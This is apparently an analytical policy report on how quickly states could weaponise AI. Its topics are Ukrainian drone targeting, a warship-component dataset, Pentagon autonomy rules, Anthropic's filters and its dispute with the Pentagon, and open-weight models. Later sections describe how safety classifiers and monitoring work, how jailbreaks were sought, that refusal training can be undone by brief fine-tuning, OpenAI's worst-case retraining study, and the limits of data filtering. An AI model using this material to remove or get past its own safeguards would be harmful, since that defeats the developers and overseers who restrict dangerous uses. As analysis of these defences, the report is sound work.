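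CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that this kind of navigation raised the strike success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At those rates, a unit would need five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting high success rates. But even half the gain would save several drones per target.

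Ukrainian companies start from open-source computer-vision software rather than a frontier model. They train small models on small sets of images from their own combat flights, social media or the defence ministry's collection. They load the trained model onto a compact chip, sometimes with its own camera, and sell it as a module that fits small drones, long-range drones or gun turrets on ground robots.

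According to Gupta and Reddie, these models have millions of weights, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which has about a fourteenth of the computing power of the H200, an advanced data-centre chip. A frontier model needs far more than that. If it ran in a data centre, it would have to guide the drone over the same radio link that jamming breaks.

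A working module still needs regular engineering. Russian forces use decoys and camouflage, so engineers have to keep retraining the models on new images. Bad weather interferes with the sensors, and fast-moving targets are hard to track. Ukraine also fields around 400 types of drones, and the module has to work with the cameras and flight controls of each type that carries it. Ukraine gets both images and live tests from daily combat, while a country at peace would have to arrange its own.

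Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). By mid-2026, CSIS described target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine.

### A dataset of warships

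In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun on Roboflow, a public website for sharing images and training vision models. The name means "Zeus's Shield" and is a Chinese term for Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset's 608 images, most of which show American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. Others show ships from Japan, South Korea, Australia and several other countries. Boxes drawn on the images mark the ships' radars and missile launchers.

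Researchers often train models to find ships, which helps governments catch illegal fishing and sanctions evasion. Those models normally mark the whole ship. Labelling the position of a destroyer's radar comes close to work with no civilian purpose, because a coastguard looking for illegal trawlers has no use for that information.

Even so, the Berkeley team could not establish who had made the dataset or why. The account name suggested a link to ShanghaiTech University, and the team thought someone had probably published the images by accident. The creator could have been an academic, a navy scientist or a student hoping to impress defence employers.

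To test how useful the images were for training, the team used 557 of them to train YOLOv8, a widely used object detector that can run on small drones, and kept 51 for testing. Newer vision models were more accurate but too demanding for such hardware. The team then built a simulated destroyer at sea and tested the detector on views like those from a small drone or a satellite. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more of the right objects and marks fewer wrong ones.

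| Test images | Overall score | Share of components found | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the dataset | 0.926 | Not published | Not published |
| Simulated, all angles | 0.45 | 26% | 87% |
| Simulated, from the side and above | 0.49 | 31% | 86% |
| Simulated, from nearly overhead | 0.34 | 18% | 92% |

The detector was usually right when it marked something, but it missed about three-quarters of the radars and launchers. Some of the drop may reflect differences between simulated and real ships. Gupta and colleagues concluded that no military was likely to field a detector this weak, but that a small set of real images could help turn it into a powerful one. Collecting those images requires getting sensors close to foreign warships, which is difficult for a student but much easier for a navy that regularly meets them at sea.

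### How large is the step?

Collecting military images, testing against jamming and connecting navigation and tracking software to a warhead have little or no civilian purpose. They amount to a weaponization step, although the software itself has civilian uses too. This step takes fewer resources than building a nuclear weapon. The Berkeley team trained its detector on ten Nvidia P100s, an old type of data-centre chip, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Rivals can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, though encryption makes the software harder to copy.

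None of this work requires a frontier model. Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radars without an operator in the early 1990s, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out. A state without access to frontier models could therefore still build autonomous weapons, so restricting advanced chips might not prevent it from doing so.

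Frontier models could shrink the step further. They can already write software, so they could probably do much of the programming for a tracking system, and they might help label images. But they could not supply recordings from a jammed battlefield or show that a module works on a particular drone, so data collection and live testing would account for a larger share of the remaining time.

Frontier models might also be useful in the software that coordinates many drones at once. CSIS argues that this software matters more than any individual drone. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, satellite images and civilian reports, and keeps friendly drones out of each other's way. A frontier model could work inside a system like Delta much as Claude worked inside Maven, with fairly little alteration. The drones would still need small onboard models for when the link fails.

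### What outsiders can see

Large military programmes are easy to notice. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon aims to establish by October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the armed forces are also creating new career paths for specialists in autonomous weapons. The 2027 budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office set up in late 2025 with $225 million, was roughly $54 billion. A foreign government can learn from such plans that the United States wants many more autonomous weapons, but not how well their software works.

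Inspecting the weapons doesn't settle the matter either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish two missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which a treaty banned. No comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do. Two drones that look identical may carry different software, and their owner can change it after an inspection.

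Experts disagree about how much autonomy even fielded weapons have. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can apparently choose and attack targets without an operator. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest. But the same paper later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

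The difference may also lie in a military's orders. The American defence company Anduril makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still had to approve each attack. Dropping that approval might take only a software update and new instructions from the military, and outsiders would probably learn of the change only after the drones had been used.

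### Legal reviews and testing rules

Armed forces also put weapons through reviews that civilian products never face. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review the legality of new weapons. Gupta and Reddie argue that AI for recognising targets, steering munitions or breaking into networks counts as a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile or a data centre. On that reading, a military should review the software even when it buys no new hardware.

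The US Department of Defense has an additional policy for autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It covers every stage from design to use, and includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to the copy in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The same applies when engineers make an existing weapon autonomous. A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change beyond what the old approval covers. Retraining a drone to ignore a new decoy would probably stay within the old approval, but retraining it to attack a different class of target might not.

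The directive has large exceptions. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version exempts some supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, however autonomous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) cites a Pentagon official who explained that other policies govern them. How the directive treats software that plans an attack and assigns targets to ordinary drones is less clear. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include such software.

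These rules may change quickly. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for both faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a revision might compress testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate bill would write some of the testing rules into law.

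A government in a hurry can waive a senior official's approval. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* already covers how the Pentagon must report waivers. Skipping the tests is riskier. A navy that tested the Zhousidun detector only on the dataset's own images would think it worked very well, and might discover in battle that it missed most of its targets. Technical testing therefore delays military use more reliably than legal review does, although a military that can afford to lose cheap drones may test them in combat.

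### Biological weapons

After a model's advice, much more physical work remains in biology than in hacking. Gupta and Reddie distinguish between describing a nerve agent and designing a way to make one, and that distinction also matters in biology. A state with a workable design would still need skilled laboratory staff, production and a means of delivery.

The tests on virology protocols suggest that models can help specialists solve some of the laboratory problems, so the remaining work may shrink. It would not disappear, because somebody still has to carry out the procedures and check the results. Outsiders could in principle see laboratories and production sites, but medicine and vaccine research use similar ones. Delivery equipment may be stronger evidence of military purpose, though it would probably appear late in a programme.

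### The uses compared

The table applies to a state that has enough computing power and can get a suitable model, from its developer or as a download. "Gap" means substantial work remains for that use.

| Use | Technical alteration | Developer's permission | Fielding | Physical delivery | Could outsiders see the remaining work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Little | Possible gap if the developer hosts the model | Small for established cyber forces; gap for others | None beyond servers and access to the target | Rarely |
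| Planning | Little to modest | Possible gap if the developer hosts the model | Gap for large campaigns; small for a single raid | None for the plan; existing forces carry it out | Partly, through contracts and large data platforms |
| Target recognition | Gap: military images, a small vision model and retraining | Little, because open-source models are good enough | Gap: testing with real sensors | Small: a camera and a chip | Rarely, unless someone publishes the data |
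| Autonomous weapons | Gap: tracking, navigation and resistance to jamming | Little, for the same reason | Gap: live tests and, in some countries, senior review | Gap: airframes, munitions and production | The hardware often, the degree of autonomy rarely |
| Biological | Little for advice | Possible gap if the developer hosts the model | Gap: specialist staff and laboratory work | Gap: production and delivery | Sometimes, but much of it resembles civilian research |

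## Do a developer's safeguards and terms of use create a gap?

A military may need the developer's permission to use a closed frontier model for hacking, planning or biology, because the developer keeps the weights and sells access. If getting permission took as long as Iran would need for its detonators and metalwork, rivals would get the same kind of warning time that a weaponization step gives them. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a good test, because the company sold one model under two sets of safeguards and refused to allow the Pentagon two uses of its technology.

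### How a developer controls a closed model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request, so it can block some before the model answers. Anthropic built a system of this kind for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, so they flag some harmless requests too, but they flag requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

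In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many requests, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that its staff can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

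Filters therefore work best alongside monitoring. At Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 percent, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the safeguards at least once. A developer that notices the early failures can close the account before the tenth attempt. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

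A developer can also vet customers before giving them access and forbid particular activities in its terms of use. The terms are the weakest of these controls, because a developer that cannot see what a customer is doing has to trust the customer to follow them.

### One model sold as two products

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards in place.

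Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. Its September system card (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Anthropic invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

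An approved customer does not have to engineer the model's hacking ability, because Anthropic only has to remove the filters. Anthropic charges the same price with or without them. An application is also weak evidence of military intent, because banks and power companies have good reasons to look for flaws in their own systems.

The wait for permission can still be very long. A state can shorten weaponization by hiring more engineers, but extra effort won't get Mythos for an army that Anthropic will never approve. That army has to deceive Anthropic, defeat the filters or find another model. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 is poor evidence of how well Fable's filters would withstand a foreign intelligence service, because even the later Claude Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests.

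### When Washington cut off foreign users

The government can also decide who gets access. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Enterprise AI World, links the order to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind, and noted that Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

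The order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* points out. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

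Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks later the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small approved group but kept Fable 5 blocked. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so restoring it first suggests that officials trusted vetted users more than filters. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

The episode shows how quickly a government can close access to a hosted model for foreigners, including allies. The order also gave the US government a say in Anthropic's foreign sales while the company was in court over what it could refuse to sell at home.

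### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together closely before they fell out. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and reached an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic had also loosened its terms, and by January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

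Anthropic set these limits in its terms of use but had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

| Control | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Weaker model answers flagged requests | Lifted for approved fields | None that can intervene |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days | Same | Anthropic cannot see prompts |
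| Vetting | Open to all customers | Approved organisations only | Pentagon and its contractors run the systems |
| Contract | Terms of use | Terms of use | Two prohibited uses |

The disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January Hegseth required all the Pentagon's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use".

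Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic was also concerned that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Pentagon officials thought the law should set the limits and a company should not add its own. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that identify the operation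 as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

The think tank AFPI, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington appeal, makes the Pentagon's case more strongly, arguing that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A commander does need to know before a mission whether the software will be available. But Anthropic could not stop a model once it was delivered, so its veto consisted of a contract term and whatever pressure it could apply afterwards.

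Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which the government could use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Claude was still in Maven when the war with Iran began a day later.

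Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It won in California on 27 August and lost in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on 25 September.

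| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage or subversion | Manipulation, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | Government punished Anthropic for criticism | Pentagon acted on the refused contract term, not the criticism |
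| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

The courts disagree less about the technology than the results suggest. Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic had no back door into deployed models, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit's majority was concerned with later versions. It reasoned that the Pentagon will need new models and that Anthropic, which shapes each one in training, might build its own limits into the next. Judge Gregory Katsas said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" this (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

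Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or be labelled a national security threat. Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about sabotage, but the majority's reading is in force.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because, since 2018, it has reversed three major rulings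 that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Why a home government is different

Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's terms. Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. The case is about how far the government may punish a developer for refusing, so the outcome matters a great deal to developers but has much less effect on how soon the military gets a model.

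A government has several ways around a domestic developer's refusal, including bargaining, compulsion and changing supplier. The Pentagon had already bargained for most of what it wanted, including permission for offensive cyber operations, before the dispute became public. Bargaining continued after the designation, and in April the White House held talks with Amodei about Mythos, which the NSA was reportedly already using. Compulsion remains untested because Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Changing supplier worked within months.

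Foreign governments have much less leverage. They can't order Anthropic to supply them, and paying more won't help if Anthropic or the Commerce Department objects. An ally might negotiate access through Washington, much as Britain's AISI has negotiated it directly with the companies, but it could lose that access suddenly. Private hackers have even less bargaining power, and account closures and filters can slow them considerably.

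The controls are therefore strongest against users whom the US government also wants to stop. For the American military, the remaining barrier depends on which contract terms the developer will accept. Removing Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have required changing Claude Gov, because they were not built into the model.

Amodei's point about reliability complicates this slightly. If Claude could not be trusted to choose targets alone, the Pentagon would have had to do engineering work before using it that way. But that gap comes from the model's limits, so it would exist under any contract. Anthropic's terms also barred a use that hardly needs a frontier model, while permitting hacking, for which a frontier model needs the least further work.

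### What refusal costs, and what it reveals

Defenders of developer controls could reply that a developer's refusal still hurts the military. The Pentagon had to replace Claude across its classified systems during a war. Withholding new versions would also hurt more over time. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model left unchanged for a year would handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest models could.

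A developer's refusal delays a military until the developer gives in, or until a willing rival has an equally good model and the military has installed it, whichever comes first. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If rivals had needed seven months to catch up, and installation had then taken four and a half months, the longest that Maven's switch could have taken, a refusal could have delayed the military by nearly a year. That would match the longest recent estimate for Iranian weaponization. But the developer would have had to hold out the whole time, and Anthropic never tried to keep Mythos from the government.

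When several companies sell comparable models, one developer's refusal delays military use by little more than the time it takes to install a competitor's model. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would be much harder to get around, but each would have a reason to abandon it, since its own contract would be more valuable if the others refused.

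The developer also bears costs. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, calling this risk "relatively contained" compared with that of judges interfering in the military's AI supply during a war. The trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. Other companies that might have refused quietly may now decide that they can't afford to.

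Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demand public. Foreign governments learned the exact wording the Pentagon wanted, the two uses in dispute and, from the court record, how little Anthropic could see of the military's work. They would not have learned this from an ordinary contract negotiation. The demand shows that the Pentagon wanted no outside limits. But because "all lawful uses" covers payroll as well as missiles, it does not show that the Pentagon had started work on a particular weapon or surveillance programme.

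This kind of warning also depends on a developer being willing to refuse and able to say so publicly. The suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms caused no comparable dispute, so they gave rivals no such warning. In a country where companies cannot sue the defence ministry or criticise it in the press, even a refusal might stay secret.

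## Is safety training a barrier once a model's weights are public?

Anthropic could bargain with the Pentagon because the Pentagon depended on it for each new version of Claude. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that leverage, since an army can download the model without asking. It also gives up most of its safeguards, because filters, monitoring and account closures work only while the developer runs the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, points out that this loss is permanent, because users can share copies and run them on private systems that nobody else can monitor.

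Licences don't replace these controls. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. According to TechInformed, K3's licence lets people use and modify the model, and the licence's conditions for large businesses don't apply to internal use. An army that ran K3 only on its own networks apparently wouldn't need an agreement with Moonshot.

Safety training is the main safeguard that stays in the model after release. But it works by adjusting the weights, and someone who has the weights can adjust them again.

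### Removing refusals

Researchers found in 2023 and 2024 that anyone with a model's weights could remove its refusals for a sum trivial to a state. Developers have since tried to make safety training harder to undo. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reviewed those attempts in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and found that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently defeat them. A step is one small update to the weights, and training a model takes many thousands of them. In 2026 AISI still called refusal training "often easily reversible".

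Some open-weight models rarely refuse in the first place. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, only occasionally declined hacking tasks and that its refusals were easy to bypass. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network.

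K3 was much worse at these tasks than the best American models, which the evaluators tested with their safeguards switched off. It completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Another test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

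K3 attempted everything the testers asked, so removing refusals wouldn't have raised its low scores. Removing refusals only gives access to abilities the model already has. Adding an ability takes suitable data, computing power and people who know the subject well enough to tell whether the training has worked.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI studied both kinds of change before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had machine-learning experts, good training software and at least $1 million for computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They played that role themselves, training the larger gpt-oss model further with OpenAI's own methods. One version complied with almost every harmful request and kept its scores on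 general tests. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on creating biological threats | Zero, because the model refused | Above the expert baseline |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below experts | Still below experts |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | Below OpenAI's o3 | Slightly better, within the margin of error; still below o3 |
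| Simulated network attacks | No success without hints | No success without hints |

The model's biology scores rose partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable, especially at using a web browser. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran separate tests and found the two models about equal.

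Removing refusals made no difference on the hacking tests, because gpt-oss had never refused them. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But Wallace and colleagues set out the study's weaknesses, including small training sets, simple tools and a lack of real zero-day exploit examples, which an intelligence service would have.

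A state could also tolerate more failures from the model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. That many attempts is practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on their own computers, but much less so on a monitored network.

If general weaknesses held gpt-oss back, a better general model should be better at hacking even if nobody trains it for military use. This is roughly what happened. Every model OpenAI studied failed the network attacks without hints, and less than a year later K3 completed The Last Ones once. A state that wants a better hacking model might therefore gain more by waiting for the next open release than by retraining a current model.

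### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Because refusals are easy to remove, some developers try to stop a model from learning dangerous material at all. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this defence. O'Brien and colleagues trained several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, about 400 times fewer than K3. For some models, they first removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

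The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards that developers add after training.

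By a state's standards, however, this was a small attack. It ran for about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost $340 even at $10 per chip-hour, while the attacker OpenAI imagined had at least $1 million. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage more, and that a few thousand extra steps would cost very little. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time. The collection they used has about 24,000 documents and contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, yet its creators reported spending over $200,000 on it and the related tests.

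Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. This weakness may be less serious than it seems, because anyone who can find the right text can also read it without a model.

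Partially filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but not those used for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and found that they performed about equally well in biology.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a similar defence against hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight successor to K3 that it released in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not push the limits of freely available models, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-assisted hacking. Moonshot measured the effect with its own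 test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 percent to 19 percent. But they undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, released three months earlier. Anyone who wanted a slightly better hacking model could also download V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

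Moonshot may also have made its cuts too late in training for them to be thorough. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in the training that followed. If so, the new model probably still contained whatever K3's base had learned about hacking. O'Brien's team filtered the data from the start, so retraining would probably reverse Moonshot's cuts more easily than O'Brien's, though nobody has published a direct comparison.

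Hacking is probably also harder to filter out than biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Methods for growing a particular virus fit that description, but writing exploits takes ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and it still solved most of the hacking tasks after the cuts.

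### Against a state with its own experts

Filtering protects best against people who don't have the removed knowledge and can't easily get it. A small group without a biologist might not know which documents to give a filtered model or whether its answers are right. Similarly, AISI considers even easily disabled safeguards useful against accidents and unsophisticated users.

A state with a biological weapons programme would have specialists to write the training data, and $200,000 would be a minor expense. Filtering would slow the state down a little at most. But such a state has the least need for the model's knowledge, because its specialists already have that knowledge. They would gain more from help with analysis and routine laboratory problems, and a filtered model could still give much of that help once they had supplied the documents.

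In hacking, established cyber powers are even better placed to undo the cuts, because they could draw training data from the software flaws, past operations and practice ranges they already have. How far this would raise K3.1 Pro's score is unknown, but a small increase would offset 9.5 percentage points.

The Chinese government could also ask Moonshot for the version the company has already trained without the cuts, much as the Pentagon bargained with Anthropic over Claude. There is no public evidence that Beijing has asked, but because it can, Moonshot's decision restricts foreign governments and private hackers more than it restricts Beijing.

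### What China's military has asked for

Most public evidence of military use of open-weight models comes from China, where the military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its purchasing requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the PLA was already looking for AI for command, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting in 2023 and 2024. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, PLA units began asking for the company's models by name.

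McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe several of these requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article supporting tighter limits on chip exports. A Reuters investigation from October 2025, which BusinessWorld reprinted, adds examples from patents, research papers and a defence company's publicity.

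| Who | Model | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA unit in Anhui, March 2025 | DeepSeek and other large models | Cyber training range with automated attack and penetration | Purchasing request |
| PLA research laboratory, May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | Request for 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
| PLA unit, August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis, image comparison | Purchasing request |
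| PLA, date not given | DeepSeek | Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles | Purchasing request |
| PLA, date not given | DeepSeek | Propaganda and "psychological attack" | Purchasing request |
| Norinco, a state-owned arms maker | DeepSeek | P60 vehicle for combat support | Unveiled in February 2025 |
| Beihang University | DeepSeek | Drone-swarm decisions against small, slow, low-flying targets | Patent filing |
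| Xi'an Technological University | DeepSeek | Assessing battle scenarios | Researchers' own account |

Most of these documents show what someone wanted or proposed, not what the PLA has in service. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents can't show how widely the PLA has adopted AI. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) counted dozens of notices naming DeepSeek over six months, while the PLA's purchasing site posts about 25,000 notices a day.

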